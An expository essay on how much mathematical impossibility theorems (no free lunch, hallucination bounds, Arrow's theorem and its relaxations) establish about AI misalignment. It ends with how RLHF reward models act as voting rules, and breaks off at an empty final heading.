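# How much mathematical inevitability arguments for AI misalignment actually establish

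## What an inevitability theorem is and how to test one

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what the relevant people want. Many people who worry about misalignment treat it as a risk that better methods could reduce. A smaller literature offers mathematical proofs that advanced AI must be misaligned, must seek power, or must drift from its initial values. An inevitability theorem is a formal result that people present as such a proof. These theorems draw on computability theory (the study of what programs can and cannot compute), statistics, decision theory and the economics of voting. If they establish all that people claim for them, many safety researchers are pursuing something that cannot exist.

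Some of these readings are very strong. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concerns model families flexible enough to approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired, and concludes that there are "no computational escape routes". The approaches it says fail include constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But its conclusion about constitutional AI depends on the premise that following a complex constitution requires universal approximation. That premise is a claim about a training method, so it needs separate support that a proof about universal approximators cannot provide.

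### The "if" and the "then"

A correct proof guarantees that a theorem's conclusion holds if its assumptions do. Applying the theorem to real AI also requires evidence and argument that actual systems satisfy those assumptions.

Physicists call a result of this kind a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption has to be given up, though the proof doesn't identify which. In *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) compare the assumptions to dials on a combination lock. The proof shows that one combination fails, and people can try others by changing the assumptions. Their model case is Arrow's theorem about voting rules, whose assumptions economists spent decades changing. They contrast it with Bell's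 theorem in physics, which rules out a whole class of theories because most physicists treat its assumptions as fixed. A theorem about AI could be of either kind, and we can't tell which from its proof alone.

The opposite mistake is to declare a theorem's conclusion false because one of its assumptions is false. Even if rain always makes the street wet, the street can be wet for another reason when it isn't raining. Similarly, a system that doesn't meet a theorem's assumptions may still be misaligned for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

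### A robot with two doors

Many of the theorems share a few concepts, which can be introduced with the example of a cleaning robot. The robot starts in a hall with one door to the kitchen and one to the bedroom. It can try either door or wait. Once inside a room, it stays there and cleans. The doors jam one time in ten, leaving the robot in the hall, where it can try again.

The hall, the kitchen and the bedroom are states, and trying a door is an action. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, such as 1 for each minute in the kitchen and 0 for each minute anywhere else. Together these form a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each state, such as "in the hall, try the kitchen door". An optimal policy collects the most reward on average over time, usually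 with later reward counting for a little less. Here the optimal policy is to head for the kitchen and try again if the door jams. If the owner wanted the bedroom clean, the robot is misaligned no matter how much reward it collects.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a robot assigns 10 to a clean kitchen, 6 to a clean bedroom and 0 to no cleaning. A coin flip between a clean kitchen and no cleaning is then worth 5, so the robot prefers a certain clean bedroom. The numbers therefore determine which gambles the agent accepts as well as how it ranks outcomes. In an MDP, the total reward plays this role. Assuming that an agent has a utility function means assuming that a single set of numbers fits all its choices, which is a substantial assumption for any agent.

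### All, most, some

Now suppose the kitchen and the bedroom each give a reward of either 0 or 1 per minute, and the hall always gives 0. There are four possible reward functions: reward in both rooms, only in the kitchen, only in the bedroom, or in neither. These four are the domain, the set of cases that a theorem covers.

"There exists a reward function for which entering the kitchen is optimal" is true, and one example proves it. In mathematics "some" also means at least one, although in ordinary speech it suggests several. "Entering the kitchen is optimal for all of them" is false, because it fails when only the bedroom gives a reward. "Entering the kitchen is optimal for most of them" is true, because it holds in three of the four cases, counting ties. By the same count, entering the bedroom is also optimal for most of them. Neither fact helps an owner predict where the robot will go,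 because the owner chose the reward function rather than drawing it at random. "Most" also depends on how the cases are weighted, and weighting them equally is a choice. The power-seeking theorems average over possible goals, so the same issue arises there.

The order of "every" and "there is" also matters. "For every AI system there is a situation in which it fails" is much weaker than "there is a situation in which every AI system fails", because the first allows each system to fail in a different situation, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. Either claim could be true whether failures are rare or common.

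The debate over hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence, shows what happens when people lose track of these distinctions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthened an earlier impossibility result. They proved that there is a ground truth, meaning an assignment of acceptable answers to every possible input, on which every language model errs infinitely often. A diagonal argument shows why. We can number all possible models because each is a finite program. The ground truth then accepts any answer to the first input except model 1's, any answer to the second except those of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 7 therefore fails on input 7 and every later input, whatever its training data.

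That ground truth is constructed only to make the models on the list fail. A model can also hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still almost never hallucinate in use, because those inputs may be rare. There are infinitely many strings longer than a million characters, for example, and hardly anyone types one. Suzuki and colleagues proved that training can push the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. This is consistent with the negative result, but it is also conditional, and whether any particular model had enough good data is a separate question. They note that a journalist had already cited the negative result as grounds for writing that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

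Something similar happened to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. They derived a lower bound on the errors of base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, on a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. But Computerworld's headline was "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", and librarians at Illinois Tech, citing the same paper, told students that hallucinations "are inevitable".

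The post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." It reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with nearly the same share of correct answers (22% against 24%). Abstention therefore removed most of the errors with little loss of accuracy, though many errors remained.

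### Four questions

Four questions sort out most of these confusions.

1. What exactly did the authors prove, over which domain and with which quantifier?
2. Which assumption is critical, in the sense that the conclusion fails without it and real systems may not meet it?
3. What happens to the conclusion when someone relaxes that assumption?
4. How often do real systems meet it?

An answer to the second question is not by itself an objection to a theorem. In a tight theorem every assumption is needed, so a critic can always find one that the result depends on. It is more useful to identify the least realistic assumption and work out how much of the conclusion still holds under a more realistic replacement, which is sometimes nearly all of it.

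Any method that sorts *n* items purely by comparing pairs needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. Radix sort avoids this limit because it reads the digits of each number and never compares two items. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, uses this example to argue that impossibility results should work as design rules. Each result should come with a boundary that engineers can compute in advance, a measured penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. Many inevitability theorems provide none of these. They can still be true, but someone else has to work out how closely a given system fits the theorem.

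### A first case: no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert introduced in the 1990s, are good to practice on because the simplest version fits in a small table. With three inputs, A, B and C, and a rule that labels each one yes or no, there are eight possible rules. A learner sees that A is yes and B is no, and has to predict C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Fits what the learner saw |
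|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Two rules remain, and they assign C different labels. A learner that predicts yes is right under rule 3 and wrong under rule 4, and the reverse is true for one that predicts no. A more sophisticated learner must also output yes or no, so it too is right under only one of the two rules. The same holds whatever the labels of A and B, so every learner, averaged over all eight rules, is right half the time on the input it has not seen.

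*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With *n* inputs, *k* labels and *m* inputs already seen, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit the data, and exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of them assign each label to any given unseen input. In the table, *n* is 3 and *k* and *m* are both 2, so two functions fit, one for each label. The paper's larger example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 labels, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

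Data scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and keep the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this rule with keeping the method that predicts the held-back data worst. Absurd as it looks, the two rules perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions.

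This result comes from weighting the rules equally. If all eight rules are equally likely, the three labels are independent coin flips, so knowing two of them doesn't help predict the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, endorse an old criticism that a uniform distribution over possible worlds amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that no learner beats any other.

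Unequal weights can make learning possible for some data. For example, "always yes" and "always no" could each have probability 1/4, and the other six rules 1/12 each. A learner that sees yes on A and yes on B would then have two candidates left, "always yes" with weight 1/4 and "yes, yes, no" with weight 1/12, so the probability that C is yes would be (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. A learner that sees yes and then no would still be at fifty-fifty. If the weights of "always yes" and "yes, yes, no" were swapped, guessing yes for C after two yeses would be right only a quarter of the time.

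Non-uniformity by itself favours no learner, which is Wolpert's reply to critics who object only that "the real world isn't uniform". A learner benefits only if the world is non-uniform in a way that suits it. Wolpert also denies ever having claimed that problems are uniformly distributed, and describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms.

A weaker theorem still holds without any weighting. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This means that no learner is best everywhere, which is much less alarming than the claim that all learners are equal on average, because one learner could still do well on every problem that anyone cares about. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) interprets the theorem similarly, as allowing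 that many important problems may have structure a learner can pick up. The weighting can also be relaxed by degrees. One textbook version uses an even spread over inputs, which *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) replaces with a cap on Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The original theorem no longer applies under a low cap, but a modified one does.

Strong evidence suggests that real data rarely fit the uniform assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used the fact that random data almost never compresses. The chance that a uniformly random string of bits can be described in at least 20 fewer bits is below one in 500,000. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of tables on various subjects. Most of the labels compressed well below the size that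 random ones would need, and for the image collections they could reject uniform labelling with extremely high confidence. They also found that language models, even untrained ones with random weights, assign higher probability to simpler sequences, so both the models and the data are biased toward simplicity.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that it is too quick to explain the success of learning just by saying that the world is simple. Classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small gap between training error and error on new data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and no theorem yet connects that to good predictions. A learner can't rely on its track record either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the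 counting argument to whole problems instead of single inputs, and show that however many problems a learner has solved, the functions that could come next are as numerous and as evenly spread as before. Learning succeeds because some functions are more likely than others in the real world, but people know this from observation, and any learner that exploits it has to start with a bias that its data did not supply.

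## Arrow's theorem and the assumptions later work relaxed

The no-free-lunch theorems depend mostly on one assumption, that every function is equally likely. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences into a group ranking has six assumptions, and economists have spent more than seventy years changing them one at a time. Arrow proved the theorem as a graduate student and published it in 1950. It set the agenda for social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from their members' preferences. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the theorem now also comes up when developers train AI systems on the judgements of many people. No theorem about AI has had nearly as much scrutiny. Some changes to Arrow's assumptions removed the problem, and others replaced it with something nearly as bad.

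### Majorities that go in a circle

The problem goes back to an example the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three people rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the outcome.

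There are six strict rankings of three options, so three voters can submit 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle requires three different rankings that are rotations of one another, either ABC, BCA and CAB or ACB, CBA and BAC. The voters can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

The share of cases with a cycle rises with more voters if each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. A cycle needs the three head-to-head margins (A over B, B over C, C over A) to have the same sign. Only one of the three rankings that put A above B also puts B above C, so each pair of margins has a correlation of −1/3. This makes a shared sign less likely than the one-in-four chance that independent margins would give. With many voters, the margins are close to normally distributed, and the chance that all three share a sign is 1/4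 − (3/(2π)) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%.

Majority rule fails to produce a consistent ranking much more often when there are more options. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections with 10,000 voters and random rankings. Majority rule failed 27% of the time with four options, 49% with five and 69% with six. These figures include cycles among options that had no chance of winning.

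### What Arrow proved

Whereas Condorcet had found a fault in one voting rule, Arrow listed the conditions a reasonable rule should meet and asked which of all possible rules would meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five of these conditions in their modern form. Arrow built a sixth, about information, into his framework.

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
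2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It must be transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if nobody's ranking of A against B changes, the group's ranking of A against B doesn't change either, whatever happens to people's opinions of C.
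5. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
6. Ordinal information: the rule receives only each person's ranking, with nothing about how strong the preferences are or how one person's compare with another's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all six conditions when there are at least three options. Every condition is needed for this result, since simple rules can meet the other five. For example, majority voting fails only because it can cycle, a rule that always declares a tie fails only Pareto, and a rule that lets one person decide fails only non-dictatorship.

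The standard proof shows how the conditions work together. A group of people is decisive if the social ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. The group of everyone is decisive by the Pareto condition. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts, G and H. Suppose G ranks the options ABC, H ranks them BCA, and everyone else ranks them CAB. Everyone in G and H prefers B to C, so the social ranking puts B above C.

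The rule must also rank A against B. If it puts B above A, it follows H against everyone else. If it puts A above B or level with it, then transitivity puts A above C, and the rule follows G against everyone else. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank those two options, so one of the two smaller groups prevails on that pair whenever everyone else opposes it. Using Pareto and transitivity again extends this from one pair to every pair, so the smaller group is decisive too. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

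The rankings in the middle of this proof are Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of voters. The proof needs those rankings to be possible, but it doesn't need the whole first condition. Arrow already knew that a weaker version was enough. A typical proof only requires that people can hold any rankings of some three options, so ruling out a few odd combinations elsewhere doesn't affect the result.

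### Preferences that fit on a line

Duncan Black had found the most useful exception in 1948, before Arrow published. It applies when preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie on a line and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. Three housemates choosing between 18, 20 and 22 degrees for the thermostat have single-peaked preferences if one wants it as warm as possible, one wants it as cool as possible, and the third likes 20 best and 22 next.

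Black showed that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. Against any cooler setting, the median voter and everyone whose favourite is warmer will vote for the median setting, and together they are a majority. The same argument works in reverse against any warmer setting. Cycles can't arise lower in the ranking either, because among any three options on a line, the middle one is never anybody's worst. In Condorcet's example each option is somebody's worst, so no ordering of the options along a line makes those voters' preferences single-peaked.

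With an even number of voters, ties can still break transitivity. In 1980, Hervé Moulin found a way to fix this by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. This makes the number of voters odd, and the imaginary voter affects the outcome only when the real voters are tied.

Arrow himself discussed restricted domains in his 1951 book. If people care only about their own consumption, he wrote, the rule needs to cover only rankings of that kind. He required an unrestricted domain because he wanted a rule that people could choose before knowing anyone's tastes. Later economists were therefore relaxing an assumption that Arrow had stated openly, and over the following decades they studied which restrictions help and how often they hold.

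Many restrictions on people's preferences don't prevent majority voting from producing cycles. One is Arrow's own case, in which everyone is selfish. Three selfish people might vote on how to divide a pie. Plan X gives the first person two thirds, the second one third and the third nothing. In the same order, plan Y gives them nothing, two thirds and one third, and plan Z gives them one third, nothing and two thirds. The second and third people prefer Y to X, the first and third prefer Z to Y, and the first and second prefer X to Z. Selfishness rules out most conceivable rankings, but the cycle remains because there is no median plan for a majority to settle on. That would require ordering the plans along a line so that each person likes a plan less the further it is from their favorite, and these plans can't be ordered that way.

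Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to lying along a single dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments by David Miller, and by Christian List and John Dryzek, that deliberation gives people a shared view of what a choice is about, even when they still disagree about what to choose. List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that this sometimes happens, but nothing guarantees that people who talk will settle on a single dimension.

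### Preferences with strengths

Arrow let the rule use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 so that each person submits a number for every option, and asked which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even when everyone supplies numerical utilities, if there is no way to compare those utilities between people. Suppose Ann gives A a 10 and B a 0, while Bob gives A a 0 and B a 6. A has the higher total. But if nothing fixes Bob's scale relative to Ann's, we could multiply all his numbers by ten and they would represent his preferences equally well, yet B would then have the higher total. A rule that must give the same answer for both sets of numbers therefore can't use the total.

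Arrow's impossibility no longer holds if we can compare utilities between people. If we can compare the size of Ann's gain with the size of Bob's loss, we can rank options by total utility, as classical utilitarians do. If we can compare how well off people are, we can rank options by the position of the worst-off person, as in John Rawls's difference principle. Both methods meet the rest of Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for utilities. But the two methods can rank options differently, and the comparisons they rely on need to be justified.

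Grades are a less demanding kind of extra information. Suppose Condorcet's three voters keep the same rankings but grade the options as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | excellent | good | fair |
| Second voter | poor | good | fair |
| Third voter | fair | poor | good |
| Median grade | fair | good | fair |

B now wins, with A and C tied behind it. Ranking options by their median grade can never produce a cycle, because each option gets its grade separately. The method also meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a full voting method on this idea in 2007, and Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left grading out. But grading works this way only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if their standards can differ widely, the grades contain no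 more information than the rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies again.

### A weaker independence condition

Most voting rules violate independence, which is also the condition with the least obvious justification. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, thinks the best argument for it is that it prevents spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. If only first choices count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. Rubio is the spoiler because his voters would otherwise have chosen Kasich.

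But independence also forbids some results that don't involve spoilers. With three options, Jean-Charles de Borda's 1781 rule gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Suppose 45 voters rank the options x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. Then x gets 245 points and y gets 210. If the 45 move z to the bottom, x still has 245 but y rises to 255 and wins. No voter has changed how they rank x against y, so independence requires the group's order of x and y to stay the same.

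Maskin argues that the change is reasonable because the position of z is evidence about how strongly voters feel about the choice between x and y. If a voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is the full distance between that voter's highest and lowest utilities, but if z is above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. An observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options would therefore expect a voter who ranks z in between to care more about the difference between x and y.

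Maskin's modified condition requires the group ranking of two options to stay the same only when each person keeps them in the same order, with the same number of other options between them. This still rules out spoilers of the Rubio kind. Weakening this one condition is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Maskin proved that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that meets the modified condition and an unrestricted domain, treats all voters alike and all options alike, responds positively when an option gains support, and satisfies a mild consistency requirement. Under that requirement, if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at its top must also come first when the groups vote together.

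The recommendation also depends on the other axioms. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies which other rules Maskin's condition allows, and Maskin credits him with a rule for three options that meets every requirement except consistency. Maskin also assumed infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, allow a finite number by adding an axiom that limits the effect of small changes in preferences.

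A more serious objection to Borda's rule is that it can defeat a candidate whom a majority ranks first. On the original ballots above, 55 of 100 voters rank y first, but x wins. Anyone who thinks a majority's first choice should win will want a different weakening of independence. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines one with five widely accepted axioms and arrives at Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others. Split Cycle elects y on those ballots. Two careful relaxations of independence therefore lead to different winners, even in an election without a cycle.

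### Where the impossibility comes back

Later work also relaxed transitivity. Indifference is often not transitive in ordinary life, since people can't taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a thousand. Sen showed in 1969 that if strict preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, some rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, though he said his own example was unattractive.

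Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule is an oligarchy. Some group of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block any collective ranking that reverses their own strict preference. If the oligarchy includes everybody, a single objection blocks any strict preference, and Condorcet's three voters end up with a three-way tie. If it is smaller, the people outside it can never override anyone inside it. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Weakening the assumption therefore changes the theorem's conclusion only slightly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this route as unpromising.

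Rules that avoid Arrow's impossibility result by weakening independence also face the problem of strategic voting. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Borda's rule, which gives four points for first place down to one for last, gives B 11 points and A 10. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he had intended his scheme for honest people.

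Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the formula can't fix this. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then unless the rule is a dictatorship, some voter in some situation can do better by lying about their ranking. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so giving up that condition doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

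Under Black's single-peaked preferences, voters gain nothing by lying if the median favourite wins. A voter can move the result only by reporting a favourite on the far side of the median, which pushes the result further from what that voter wants. The theorem also establishes only that some opportunity to lie exists, not how common such opportunities are or whether voters could recognise them. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the instant-runoff method common in American ranked-choice elections is in practice resistant to strategic voting.

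Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule satisfying his other conditions gives an intransitive result for at least one combination of rankings. If voters rank three options at random, a single combination has probability 6<sup>−*n*</sup> for *n* voters, which is already below one in 60 million for ten voters. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a rule could satisfy all the conditions nearly all the time. In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009) kept independence and considered rules that are not close to a dictatorship and don't rank any pair of options the same way almost regardless of the votes. He showed that for such rules the probability of an intransitive result stays above a fixed positive number however many voters there are.

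This result is much stronger than Arrow's because it replaces "at least one failure" with a definite frequency. But it assumes that voters choose independently and uniformly among the six rankings, which Arrow didn't need to assume. If real voters' preferences don't fit that assumption, the bound may not apply, and how often failures occur becomes an empirical question.

### How often it happens

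Condorcet's paradox is rare in political elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, found no robust evidence of a cycle in 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every rival head to head, in 536 of 538 American ranked-ballot elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones.

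An exception is the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California. Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 votes to 11,753, but no candidate beat each of the others head-to-head. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes it as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

Condorcet winners are less common in rankings from outside politics. Only 74% of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić analysed had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers varied data including sports results and city rankings, reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall but in only 37% of the city rankings. Ties explain part of the low figure for cities, since in another 28% of those rankings some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. That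 leaves about 35% with no unbeaten city. A plausible reason for the difference between elections and city rankings is that voters tend to see candidates on a scale from left to right, while cities differ in many ways at once. The fact that few elections lack a Condorcet winner is therefore weak evidence about rankings of other subjects.

The absence of cycles is also a defence only of majority voting, because other rules can violate independence whether or not there is a cycle. Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman estimated in 2020 how often common rules break at least one of Arrow's conditions with three options, and Pandit and Cutrone extended their work to six. The table shows some of the newer results as percentages, for 100 voters and a model in which every possible set of vote counts is equally likely. Ranked pairs accepts majority preferences in order of their margins and skips any that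 would create a cycle.

| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting on each pair | 7.2 | 28.5 | 56.1 | 78.2 |
| Ranked pairs | 75.7 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Borda | 83.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Most first choices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Independence compares two sets of ballots, so an election counts as a violation if some other set of ballots agrees with it on a pair of options but gives a different result for that pair. A figure of 100% means that such a set exists for every election, but the results can still be quite stable under changes that are likely to happen. Majority voting does best because it always satisfies independence and fails only when its results are intransitive.

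Measuring the size of the violations is more informative. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) remove each candidate in turn, recount the votes, and measure how many swaps of neighbouring candidates it takes to turn the old order into the new one. A score of 1 means nothing changes, and 0 means the remaining candidates always come out in reverse. In one five-candidate election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, Borda's rule scored 0.93, or two swaps out of a possible thirty. The rule that counts first choices scored 0.80, and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73.

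Their second score measures respect for majorities. In Renfrewshire, Borda's rule got a perfect 1. The other two rules got 0.44, meaning they ranked some pair of candidates in an order that only about 31% of voters shared. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, Borda's rule most often scored highest on both measures. Sana and colleagues also restate Arrow's theorem in terms of their scores, but this version still requires perfect independence on every possible set of ballots. Unlike Mossel's theorem, it therefore gives no limit on how close to perfect a rule can come. They add that high scores aren't always desirable, since a body that represents the public may also need to give seats to minorities and react when opinion shifts.

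### Incoherent democracy or a list of choices

In 1982 the political scientist William Riker drew the most pessimistic conclusion from Arrow's theorem, arguing that democracy in the sense of government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. If the result depends on the voting rule or on who set the agenda, he reasoned, there is no popular will for it to express.

The evidence on cycles counts against the strongest form of this claim. In nearly all the political elections that researchers have checked, one candidate beats every other head to head, and that result is a fairly good indication of what the people want. Gerry Mackie has also attacked Riker's use of the independence condition. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the group's ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant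 in any normal sense. But Riker's worry still applies in some cases. In Maskin's primary, the choice between counting first choices and comparing pairs decides whether Trump or Kasich wins, even though there is no cycle. And when the question is how to divide something, as with the pie, cycles are normal.

On the other reading, the theorem lists conditions a designer can give up. An old remark is that the theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information, which suggests that the designer should either ask for less or gather more information. Guo counts it among the impossibility results that can serve as design rules. On this view, a committee setting a budget can use the median because its options lie on a line, and a jury with a shared grading scale can use grades. I think this is closer to how economists have used the theorem, though it can make the choices sound easier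 than they are.

The assumptions also need to be checked again whenever someone applies the theorem to a new subject. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied it to choosing between scientific theories, with criteria such as simplicity and fit to the data in place of voters, and argued that it threatens the rationality of the choice. Susan Hurley had already objected to a similar argument about moral values. She pointed out that a person could have had other preferences, but a moral criterion ranks given options in only one way, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking. Without that demand, known as unrestricted domain, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. But economists had proved in 1976 that an impossibility can arise even for a single fixed set of rankings, if the rule must treat any two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of preferences is the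 same. Whether Hurley's reply works then depends on whether this new condition is reasonable for moral values, which Arrow's proof can't settle.

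## Impossibility theorems for combining human preferences in AI training

Developers face a version of Arrow's problem when they train one language model on the judgements of many people. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it can score any answer, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Several authors have concluded from theorems about voting that no such method can align an AI with everyone. The people in these theorems are mostly raters or users who disagree with one another, and ranking a single pair of answers in the wrong order can count as misalignment.

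### The voting rule inside a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability. If response A's reward exceeds response B's by *d*, a rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model makes sense if raters all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, fitting the model combines their conflicting preferences into a single set of rewards, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to.

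Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this rule is the Borda count. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals that answer's average win rate in the data. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher reward, and ranking answers by average win rate is the same as ranking them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer.

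Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If an answer gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer, A scores 6, B scores 7 and C scores 2. B scores highest, although three of the five prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

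Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same example with colours in place of answers, and count the result as a failure. They also point out that A would win if C weren't there. Maskin's defence of Borda's rule applies here, since the two raters who put C between B and A may well care more about the choice between A and B than the other three do. But the defence is weaker than in an election, because the other answers are whatever a language model happened to generate. If the sample contained four versions of A instead of one, and raters split evenly between them, each version would score 13.5 and beat B, which would score 13. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but it requires a definition of how similar two answers are.

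Many developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat head to head. In the example, A beats both B and C, so A now wins. This step can change which group of raters gets the result it prefers, though engineers may think of it as removing noise.

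### What the impossibility claims assume

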